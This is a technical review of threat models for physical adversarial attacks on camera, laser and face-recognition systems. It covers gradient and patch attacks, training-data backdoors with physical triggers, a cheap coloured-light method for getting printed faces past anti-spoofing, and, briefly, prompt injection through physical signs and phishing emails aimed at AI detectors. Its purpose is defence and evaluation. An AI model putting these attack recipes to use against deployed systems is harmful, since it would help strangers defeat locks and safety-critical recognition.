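# Threat models for physical adversarial attacks: limits on input manipulation, data access and model knowledge

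## What a threat model states, and the three restrictions

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Every security claim depends on a threat model, even if it is unwritten, because no system withstands an attacker with unlimited means. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) defines a system's threat model as the adversarial goals and capabilities its designers set out to defend against, and measures security relative to that definition.

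The systems covered here pass recordings from cameras, microphones or laser scanners to a machine-learning model. Common examples are face recognition at doors and traffic-sign recognition in cars. Such models fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs made or altered to cause a wrong answer. Research papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. This rate means little on its own, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing rates across threat models. One of its examples involves a backdoor, a fault that an attacker plants during training and that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears. A backdoor's success rate and the drop in task performance that an adversarial patch causes measure different risks, so they cannot be ranked against each other.

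### One image, from the scene to the lock

Take a camera that controls a door. A person stands in front of it, and the sensor turns the light from the face into a grid of numbers. Software then finds the face, crops it and rescales it, a step known as preprocessing. A neural network called a feature extractor turns the crop into a feature vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two photographs of the same person. The system compares this vector with the one it stored when an authorised person enrolled. In the notation of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, an impersonator gets in when

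$$\|f(X^{adv}) - f(X^{enrolled})\| \le \tau$$

Here $f$ is the feature extractor, $X^{adv}$ is the image the attacker presents, $X^{enrolled}$ is the legitimate user's enrolled image, and $\tau$ is the largest distance the system accepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, this threshold is about 0.6 for the extractor FaceNet. A car's sign reader follows a similar chain with a different end. It takes in pixels and outputs the label "stop sign", and the car brakes.

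An attacker can act at any link in the chain. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists the links as physical objects, sensors and other input hardware, the digital representation, the preprocessing, the input features and the model. At the door, an attacker could wear patterned glasses, shine a light at the lens, replace the image after the camera has captured it, tamper with the cropping software or change the model's weights. The attacker could also target the enrolment database or the signal to the lock. Acting further down the chain gives an attacker more exact control, but it usually requires breaking into more of the system.

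Much research concentrates on the front of the chain. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar agents, traces 29 of its 58 attack records to a distorted observation or sensor signal. But that category combines edited image pixels with real patches, textures and light, and a threat model for a physical system needs to specify whether the attacker has to work through the sensor.

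### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing to official definitions. It gives people who write threat models a shared vocabulary, but its use is voluntary and it sets no legal standard.

The taxonomy sorts goals by the kind of damage. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, as when the door opens for a stranger. An availability breakdown keeps legitimate users from getting service, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. Most physical attacks aim at integrity, and their threat models must specify whether any wrong answer will do or only a particular one. In face recognition, the first goal is called dodging (not being recognised as oneself) and the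 second impersonation (being recognised as a chosen other person). Impersonation tends to be harder. Papernot and colleagues describe an early attack with printed eyeglass frames, in which the wearer could cause misidentification but could pass for a chosen person only to a more limited extent.

Knowledge is the information the attacker holds. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its weights. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* also includes the preprocessing, the detection threshold and the rules for responding to an alarm among the things such an attacker may know. A black-box attacker does not know the internals but may be able to query the system, that is, submit inputs and observe the answers. A no-box attacker has no access to the internals or the training set, cannot send queries, and has only a few examples of the same kind of data.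 "Gray-box" covers everything between white and black, so the term is nearly useless without further detail.

Capability is what the attacker can do. Vassilev and colleagues list control over the training data, the model, the source code and the test data (the inputs the finished model receives), along with query access. Their sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels on the training examples. Knowledge and capability overlap in practice, since an attacker who can read a file learns from it. Even so, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists access and knowledge separately. This is useful because reading the training set and changing it require different permissions and enable different attacks.

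A threat model also states when the attacker can act. During training, an attacker can poison the system by altering the data it learns from. After training, the attacker can only present inputs that the finished model gets wrong, which the NIST taxonomy calls evasion. Backdoor attacks need both stages. *LidarFooler* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim who trains a model on a third party's laser-scan dataset, into which the attacker has already inserted doctored scans. The attacker later places a matching physical trigger near an object that the victim's sensor scans. In tests with a real sensor, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 86% of the time on average. An attacker who could rearrange the scene but had no access to the training data could not have mounted this attack.

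### The printed-photo experiment of 2016

Early work on fooling neural networks assumed that the attacker could set the exact values fed to the model. This is called a digital attack. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) accepted that assumption for spam filters and malware detectors, where the whole attack can take place inside a computer. They dropped it for robots, surveillance cameras and phone apps, which receive their input through a sensor, so the attacker cannot count on adjusting individual pixels. Nobody knew whether very small perturbations, tuned to exact pixel values, would still work after passing through a camera.

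The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts the objection more bluntly, remarking that an attacker who has reached both the internal data stream and the exact model "might as well just change the prediction directly". *Invisible Mask* (2018), which describes an attack on face recognition with small infrared lights hidden in a cap, explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the device, so nobody can feed it an image edited pixel by pixel.

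The 2016 test used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The simplest of its three attacks, the "fast" method, computes

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

where $J$ is the model's error on the correct label $y_{true}$. Each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$, on a scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction increases the error. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps of this kind, and the "least-likely class" method steps towards the label the model finds least plausible. The experimenters printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and roughly straight on. They then cropped the pictures out and gave them to the same classifier. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images. With $\epsilon = 16$, the share of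 pictures that the classifier labelled correctly was as follows.

| Method | Clean, photographed | Altered, digital file | Altered, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after they are printed and photographed. Printing and photographing reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely class method succeeded almost every time on digital files but was the weakest of the three on photographed prints, while the crude fast method worked almost as well on the prints as on the files. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods depend on subtler changes, which the camera is more likely to destroy.

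They also let the attacker choose pictures that had already fooled the model digitally with at least 80% confidence. This worked very well for the fast method, reducing accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%. But it made the least-likely class method less effective, and accuracy rose from 60.0% to 87.5%. Success on digital files is therefore a poor predictor of success on photographs, and higher digital success can even accompany lower physical success.

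An attacker using the fast method could expect the classifier to get about two thirds of the images wrong. But the classifier also got about a fifth of the clean photographs wrong, so the perturbation accounts for roughly 43 percentage points. The experimenters did nothing to help their images survive printing, and they present the rates as a lower bound. Later attackers optimise over physical conditions and do better.

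The experiment removed one assumption but still assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and every weight, which the paper lists as a limitation. The experimenters also held several printouts up to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled them. They gave no success rate for this demonstration.

Digital attacks remained relevant after 2016. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who uploads an image file to a web service. That person controls every pixel. *StyleAT* (2026), a defence for face recognition, also assumes that the attacker edits an image and submits it electronically, and it leaves accessories worn in front of a camera out of scope. This threat model is right for a service that accepts uploads, but wrong for a camera mounted above a door unless the attacker has broken into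 the device.

### Three restrictions that vary separately

A demanding threat model for a physical system often combines three restrictions.

*No input manipulation* limits what the attacker can do. The attacker cannot set or edit the digital values that reach the model, but can still change them indirectly by changing the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. "No digital input manipulation" is safer wording because the original phrase is misleading if taken literally.

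*No model knowledge* means that the attacker does not have the model's architecture or weights. It does not specify whether the attacker may query the system or build a surrogate, a stand-in model of their own.

*No database access* can mean that the attacker cannot read the stored data to learn from it, or cannot write to it to corrupt it. "Database" can also mean either the training set or the enrolment records, so the phrase on its own has at least four possible meanings.

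Published attacks show that none of the three restrictions implies another. *CAAP* (2026) describes a printed patch that an attacker places on the palm to fool a palmprint reader. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), a corrupt insider enrols a face while wearing a mask so that outsiders can get past the system later. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who puts up a sign or poster carrying a malicious instruction for a model that processes both images and text.

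| Attack | Edits the digital input? | Reaches the data? | Knows the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face authentication, Wang and colleagues | Yes | No; any photo of the target will do | Yes |
| Printed photographs, Kurakin and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Palm patch, *CAAP* | No | Cannot change the training data | Yes |
| Laser-scan backdoor, Wang and colleagues | Not once the system is running | Yes, reads and adds to the training set | No |
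| Insider enrolment, *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* | Only if enrolment accepts uploads | Yes, adds an enrolment record | Yes in one version, no in the other |
| Malicious sign, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* | No | No | No, only public facts such as its name |

Sometimes a single paper varies one restriction and holds another fixed. *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models* (2023) gives its attacker full knowledge of the model in two settings. In one, the attacker hacks into the software and alters the input directly. In the other, the attacker must place extra devices at chosen points in the area so that the system counts them. Both settings are white-box, so that label alone does not distinguish them.

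The literature has no standard wording for the three restrictions. The closest match is a grid in which Papernot and colleagues sort attacks by knowledge of the model, access to its input and access to its training data. The restriction on input manipulation applies to an attacker who must go "through pipeline only". In 2016, the cell combining all three restrictions contained only one work, the printed-photo study with its phone-app demonstration.

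The NIST taxonomy is less helpful on this point. Its "testing data control" category covers anyone who perturbs the inputs of a deployed model, and it has no separate category for attackers who can do this only through a sensor. It defines a white-box attacker as one who knows both the model and the training data, so an attacker who has every weight but no training data counts as gray-box.

Individual papers depart further from the usual meanings. Wang and colleagues, who study face authentication, use "white box" for an attacker who has both the feature extractor and the target's enrolled image, and "gray box" for one who has only the extractor. Their "black box" attacker lacks the extractor but has the exact image from the enrolment database, which they rank as the hardest item to steal. A reader who took "black box" to mean "knows nothing" would get this threat model almost backwards.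 It is safer to state what the attacker can edit, read, add to and know, and to use the colour only as shorthand.

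## Choosing between the strongest attacker and a likely one

The writer of a threat model has to decide its purpose before describing an attacker. A test of a defence needs to establish whether any attacker within the stated limits can get through, while an estimate of the risk to a product needs to cover who is likely to attack, how, and with what damage. In the example of the camera-controlled door, an engineer who has trained the face reader to resist patterned glasses should test it against someone who knows how that training worked. The building's owner may worry more about a visitor who holds up a printed photograph.

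### Testing a defence against the strongest attacker

The case for assuming a strong attacker rests largely on defences that failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Under the defence papers' own threat models, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences, which trained the model on adversarial examples, held up as claimed.

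One of the broken defences randomly resized each image and added a blank border before classification, so the attacker never knew which version the model would receive. Its inventors' strongest attack left the classifier correct on 32.8% of the images. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with a technique called expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker changes the image according to the average

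$$g = \frac{1}{k}\left[\nabla f(t_1(x)) + \dots + \nabla f(t_k(x))\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f$ is the classifier's output, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $t_1$ to $t_k$ are random changes of the kind the defence makes. The attacker averages the gradient over many random versions of the image to find the direction that works best across all of them. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.0%. The technique also suits physical attackers, who cannot know the exact angle or lighting of the photograph but can average over the possibilities.

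The resizing defence looked strong only because its inventors had tried a weak attack. A defender has to show that no attack works, so a single successful one refutes the defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to include an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works.

In their view, "any compelling threat model" must at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm and send queries. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

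This minimum does not require white-box access, because the weights and the training data can stay secret. But it rules out the strictest version of "no model knowledge", in which the attacker knows nothing about the model and cannot query it. All nine defences classified image files, so the minimum does not determine whether the attacker must work through a camera. A threat model for the door can limit the attacker to the camera and still meet the minimum.

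### Why a secret design is weak protection

The demand to reveal the architecture follows a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that many people know a design, every copy of a device contains it, and the maker cannot replace it after a leak as easily as a key.

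In a face reader, the architecture and training algorithm correspond to the design, and the weights are closer to a key. They make a poor key because every unit sold may carry the same weights, and changing them means retraining the model.

One of the nine ICLR defences rebuilt each image from small patches of clean images, a process called quilting. Athalye and colleagues broke it, but they add that it may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the quilting works. A vendor could truthfully make that narrower claim, but it would hold only until the details leaked. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a company may keep its design secret, as long as its security claim still holds when the secret gets out.

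### Evidence about attackers outside the laboratory

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group of academics and industry researchers that includes staff of Meta and Norton, make the opposing case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that attackers mostly use simple tricks and that threat models should account for cost. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

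They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector classifies screenshots, so, as with a camera, the attacker controls what is captured but not the image file. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly altered the style of the company name (25 pages), blurred the logo (23) or cropped it (20). Such tricks don't require gradients and have confused text-reading software for decades.

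The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so the analysts would never have seen a well-made adversarial example that produced a confident wrong answer. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that nobody can tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients or guessed. When they presented the work in February 2023, they asked the audience whether the title's claim was true and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

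Their account of Facebook's spam filter shows how much a threat model can leave out when it covers only the machine learning model. The filter has four layers, which check in turn whether a bot is acting, whether the account is legitimate, whether its behaviour looks like a spammer's and whether the content breaks the rules. The neural networks that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. The first layer blocks rapid repeated queries, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. A door that locks after several failed attempts would similarly obstruct query-based attacks.

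Attack papers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, but a 2021 contest shows why that measure is not enough. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page.

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First, two people | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third, one person | 608 | 12 |
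| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners used about half as many queries as the third-placed contestant but finished a month later. They had waited to see what others scored, so their finishing date is a poor measure of their effort, and the organisers' logs do not record hours worked. The fourth team probably automated its search and so may have needed little human effort. Which attack is most practical depends on whether the attacker is short of queries, time or skill.

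Few researchers report such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real systems, and only three gave a cost in dollars. The group proposes that the writer of a threat model estimate how likely an attack is by weighing the attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost, then combine that likelihood with the possible damage to get the risk. A countermeasure is worth building if the risk justifies its price.

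### How each side answers the other

People who favor assuming the strongest attacker can reply that a lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence about future ones. An estimate of the skill an attack requires also goes out of date when someone publishes a tool that automates the skilled part.

They can also point out that an attacker does not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes up the objection by describing an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. A defence that only spoils gradients does not protect against this search.

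The other side answers that strong defences cost money and reduce accuracy. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that a company's need for a robust model depends on how likely and how frequent attacks are, and on how much accuracy the robust model loses. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a system, and its operators do not intend it to answer outsiders' queries. The paper concludes that costly defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit there. Its claim about real attackers relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence of what attackers do.

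Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a defence tested only against attackers with limited knowledge may violate Kerckhoffs's principle. They still consider such defences worth studying because these attackers are the more likely threat to deployed systems.

They also warn against the opposite error, which matters when combining the three restrictions. A paper can describe an attacker who has almost no knowledge or access yet carries out a very sophisticated attack. That is unrealistic if a simpler method would achieve the same goal. For example, someone who wants a car to brake doesn't need an optimised sticker if a flat "phantom" image of a person works, and researchers have stopped real cars with such images.

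The two sides disagree much less once they state their purposes. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say it is appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies to prioritize common threats.

| Choice | Testing a defence | Estimating the risk to a product |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | At least the architecture and training algorithm | What a plausible attacker could buy, find or guess |
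| Queries | Allowed | As many as the product's limits and alarms permit |
| Computing power | No artificial limit | What the likely attacker can afford |
| Money, time and skill | Left out | Estimated and stated |
| Meaning of a failed attack | Weak evidence, unless the attacker adapted to the defence | This route is unattractive at present costs |

A company may need to consider both the strongest attacker and a likely one. If it sells a door's face reader as resistant to adversarial glasses, it should test that claim against the strongest attacker. It can then estimate the risk from likely attackers to decide whether to spend the next part of its budget on defending against the glasses or on a better lock.

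Newer reports show criminals targeting AI models directly, still with simple methods. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes phishing emails containing text meant to trick AI security tools into judging them harmless. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime, which sells email protection and so has an interest in the threat. An attacker can write such text by hand, which fits the view that real attackers choose low-effort methods, but the report does not show how often anyone attacks cameras.

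### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

A risk estimate needs facts about deployed systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports an anonymous 43-question survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. Participants were unpaid and came from personal contacts, social media and online communities. About half had models in production. The sample leaned towards Europe and North America. Some questions were left unanswered by 70 people, and the percentages below include those missing answers in the total.

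| Answer about outsiders' access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Training data closed to outsiders | 71.6% |
| Model closed to outsiders | 75.5% |
| Conditions for white-box evasion met | 4.1% |
| Conditions for black-box evasion met | 34.6% |
| No queries allowed | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 queries | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 queries | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 queries | 1.1% |
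| Unlimited queries | 15.6% |

White-box evasion requires an outsider to have access to the model and be able to submit inputs to it, and few respondents reported that outsiders could do both. The share is about eight times as large when access to the model isn't required. Assuming a white-box attacker therefore overstates what most outsiders can do, but about a third of respondents still met the conditions for a black-box attack.

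The number of queries an attacker can make matters as much as whether they can make any. Among respondents who answered the question about query limits, about 45% allowed no queries, and most of the others allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Research has concentrated on the range in between. Of eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries and only two needed fewer. Grosse and colleagues want more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, or that succeed without the exact data or the model's outputs. They also caution against treating a query limit as permanent protection, because the operator can change it at any time.

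Attackers may have more access to training data and models than these answers suggest. Of the respondents whose training data was inaccessible, only 47.1% said that none of it came from public sources, where an attacker might tamper with it before collection. In addition, 48.1% of all respondents adapted models from third parties. An outsider who identifies the original model knows a good deal about the adapted model's design, which is another reason not to rely on secrecy.

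These figures are less informative about cameras. The respondents worked on all kinds of AI, and only 9.2% of their companies made cars or supplied carmakers. Most of the questions concerned access to data, models and outputs, which a company grants through software. A respondent could truthfully answer "no queries" for a camera that films a public street, although anyone can walk past it with a printed sign. The passer-by might not see the result, and 7.4% of respondents did describe systems that let outsiders submit inputs without seeing outputs. Someone writing a threat model for a sign-reading system can use the survey as a rough guide to who can reach the model or its training data, but has to inspect the site to find out who can reach the scene.

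Grosse and colleagues also note that respondents could report only the access they knew about. A stolen device or a careless supplier would not appear in the answers, so the real exposure may be greater than reported.

### A cheap attack with coloured light

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) aimed to build an attack that an amateur could carry out, which they call AdvColor. The attacker holds a printed portrait of an authorised person up to the camera and shines coloured light on it. In the kind of face reader they studied, an anti-spoofing model first separates live faces from prints and screens. The reader then checks the image quality and compares the face with its records. The coloured light is meant to get the print past the anti-spoofing model, and the portrait already matches the authorised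 person.

The light source and a tripod cost less than $38. Under ordinary light, 7% of the prints fooled the anti-spoofing model. In the best arrangement of coloured light, camera and print, 96% fooled it and 88% got past the whole system. The researchers photographed the prints with an iPhone and fed the photographs to models on a computer, so the test included real light and a real lens but no commercial door reader.

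The $38 does not include the search for the right colour. Cao and colleagues ran that search in simulation, using only the anti-spoofing model's final decisions and the image-quality scores. When they accounted for changes in angle and lighting, the search took 24,315 queries on average. At most about 24% of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey allowed that many queries.

Later attackers might not have to search for a colour. Cao and colleagues found that a few colours worked on many faces, and with the lamp at 30 degrees, the best of three fixed colours got 87% of the prints through the whole system. A threat model for this attack should therefore specify whether the attacker has to find a colour or already has one that works on the target.

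The attack succeeded much less often against commercial products. The researchers could not run their search on two companies' anti-spoofing models, so they submitted 500 photographs taken under randomly coloured light. These fooled one model 10.6% of the time and the other 3.2%. The products also had protections that the laboratory system lacked. They required a view of the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper, and one often rejected photographs taken in coloured light. Because the experiment changed both the choice of colours and the target, it does not show how much of the drop came from better protection.

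To defend against AdvColor, Cao and colleagues retrained their anti-spoofing model on coloured images, but this made it worse at separating real faces from fakes in ordinary images. Its score on that task, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.98 to 0.86. AdvColor still fooled the retrained model 85% of the time, though the search now needed more than 33,000 queries. A company that expected few such attacks might reasonably decide against retraining.

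The researchers then asked industry professionals which attacks worried them. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each $20. The main text lists 40 participants, but the demographic table adds up to 50, which fits the reported percentages better. Most were engineers, and all said they were at least somewhat familiar with adversarial attacks.

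Of these participants, 78% considered visible attacks, such as patches and coloured light, more harmful in practice than changes too small to see, and 98% thought visible attacks were easier to carry out. All agreed that an attack becomes a serious threat only if the equipment is cheap, and about 70% also mentioned a low need for expertise. Their answers make sense for an unattended door, where nobody is there to notice a purple light.

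The survey is weaker evidence that AdvColor itself is dangerous. Participants rated it the easiest attack of all, but Cao and colleagues, who designed it, had shown them descriptions and performance figures for it and the other attacks. Half of the participants also said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues found only a handful of incidents in the public database. Companies may keep such complaints private, but without details of the cases, the survey cannot establish how often these attacks happen.

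## Stating what the attacker can change in the scene or the input

A threat model that rules out "input manipulation" usually bars only digital editing, so the attacker can still change objects, clothing or light in front of the sensor. A stricter reading bars the attacker from changing anything at the moment of recognition. For example, wearing patterned glasses in front of a face recognition system is allowed under the usual reading but not under the strict one.

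Published definitions mostly support the usual reading, but they differ on what the attacker cannot change. In Kurakin and colleagues' definition, a physical attacker cannot set the exact values fed to the model and can influence them only by placing objects in view of the camera or making sounds that the microphone picks up. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) bars the attacker from tampering with the sensors, memory or data pipeline, so the attacker can only present things to the camera. Both definitions allow a sticker on a road sign, but only the first allows one on the camera lens.

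Face authentication systems give another reason to rule out digital access. Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019) point out in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain* that an attacker who could feed images straight into such a system would not need an adversarial example. An ordinary digital photograph of an authorised person would work, because it has no traces of a screen or print for the anti-spoofing model to detect.

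### From small changes everywhere to large changes in one place

In the standard digital problem, the attacker looks for the small change that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is the change to each pixel, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from $y$. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, which keeps the change hard to see. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.

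A physical attacker has a different problem:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t((1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot p)),\,y)\big]$$

The attacker now designs a pattern $p$, such as the print on a sticker. The mask $M$ is a grid with ones where the image shows the pattern and zeros where it shows the original scene. Each $t$ is one combination of viewpoint, distance and lighting under which the camera might record the result. $T$ is the range of these combinations and how often each occurs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The mask replaces the limit $\epsilon$ as the main restriction on the attacker.

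In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) explain why a physical attacker makes strong changes to a surface within reach instead of faint changes across the whole picture. A camera may not register very faint changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly, so finely tuned values get lost. Someone who alters a road sign also cannot alter the sky behind it, which looks different from every position. To avoid suspicion, the attacker can make the pattern look like something ordinary, as Eykholt and colleagues did by shaping theirs like graffiti.

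They also added a penalty to the basic problem for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They included real photographs of signs, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, because computer-generated variations may miss physical effects. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They had trained that classifier themselves and had full knowledge of it.

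An attacker has to change the input more if the attack must work under a wider range of conditions. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, a technique that averages over such conditions. They found that a pattern needs less change if it only has to survive rotation of up to 30 degrees than if it must also survive shifting and rescaling. In their simulations, the average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for three-dimensional objects, viewed from many sides, as for flat images.

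They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. It identified the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%.

### A toy example of averaging

Suppose someone is choosing between two patterns for a pair of glasses. The invented numbers below are the model's scores for the wrong identity, where 1 means complete confidence.

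| Pattern | Straight on | From the side | Dim light | Average, all equally likely | Average, 90% straight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

An attacker who considers only the straight-on picture picks A. If all three conditions are equally likely, B is better, although it is worse straight on. A is better again in the last column, where 90% of the recordings are straight on and the other two conditions make up 5% each.

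The choice of $T$ is therefore part of the threat model. At a door where people stand on a marked spot under a lamp, the attacker's pattern only has to work in a narrow range of conditions. A pattern on a road sign has to work as a car approaches from far away, at a changing angle and in any weather. A report that an attack "works physically" is hard to use unless it also gives the range of conditions the researchers optimised for and the range they tested.

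### The cost of passing through a camera

Zhang and colleagues measured how a digital attack is affected when the model receives it through a camera. They targeted a system that finds a face, recognises it and then checks whether it is live. The attacker showed a doctored picture of an authorised person on a computer screen, and a phone photographed the screen. The test used 160 pictures of nine people.

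Removing the traces of a screen from a picture is unusually hard when the attacker must then show the picture on a screen, because the display adds new traces. The perturbation has to compensate in advance for what the display will do to the picture.

| Attack | Size of change | Success as a digital file | Success after display and recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | Larger | 100% | 42.24% |
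| Fast | Larger | 85% | 26.99% |
| Basic iterative | Smaller | 100% | 28.48% |
| Fast | Smaller | 87.29% | 8.77% |
| Averaged over conditions | Larger | 100% | 82.5% |
| Averaged over conditions | Smaller | 100% | 75% |

The first four rows show digital attacks used unchanged. They lost more than half of their successes after recapture, and those that made smaller changes lost more. The two success columns differ slightly in what they measure, because the digital files had to fool only the anti-spoofing network, while the recaptured pictures had to pass all three steps. This probably matters little, since the anti-spoofing network caused at least 92% of the averaged attacks' failures.

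Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the lost success with two changes. They started from a realistic picture, made by photographing the screen with a second phone of the same model as the target's. They then optimised the perturbation over 2,000 copies of that picture, with small random changes in rotation, scale, position, perspective, brightness, contrast, blur and colour. The averaged attack's larger perturbation distorted the picture slightly less than the corresponding basic iterative one, so the improvement did not come from a stronger perturbation.

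In this experiment the basic iterative method did better than the fast method at both sizes, whereas in the printed-photo experiment of 2016 the fast method survived the camera better than the iterative ones. The two experiments used different tasks, displays and models, so neither ranking is a general rule about which kind of perturbation survives a camera.

The number of attempts matters too. Most face readers allow several tries before they lock. For one person in the study, 12 of 20 doctored pictures failed. An attacker who picks three of the 20 at random gets in unless all three are failures, which gives a success rate of

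$$1-\frac{12}{20}\cdot\frac{11}{19}\cdot\frac{10}{18}\approx 80.7\%$$

Averaged over all nine people, three attempts raised the rate for the larger change from 82.5% to 97.04%. A threat model for the door should specify how many times a stranger may try, because a failure rate that looks acceptable for one attempt will otherwise make the door seem safer than it is.

### When researchers simulate the physical change

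Many papers on physical attacks never use a camera. They paste a picture of a sticker or a pair of glasses onto a digital image and call the attack "physically realizable". *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) acknowledges that this attacker is somewhat stronger than one who has to make the object, but uses "physical" and "physically realizable" interchangeably. *StyleAT* similarly treats digital make-up and pose changes, without camera noise, as an upper bound on what their physical counterparts could achieve.

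An upper bound on attack success is useful to a defender because a model that withstands every pattern anyone could digitally paste onto the glasses should also withstand the ones that survive printing. But a particular patch may succeed more often in the real world than in simulation.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) printed patches, attached them to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each object from different positions. They compared the results with a common simulation that warps a flat image of the patch to fit the viewpoint and pastes it in.

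| Distance and angle | Real photographs | Flat simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% |
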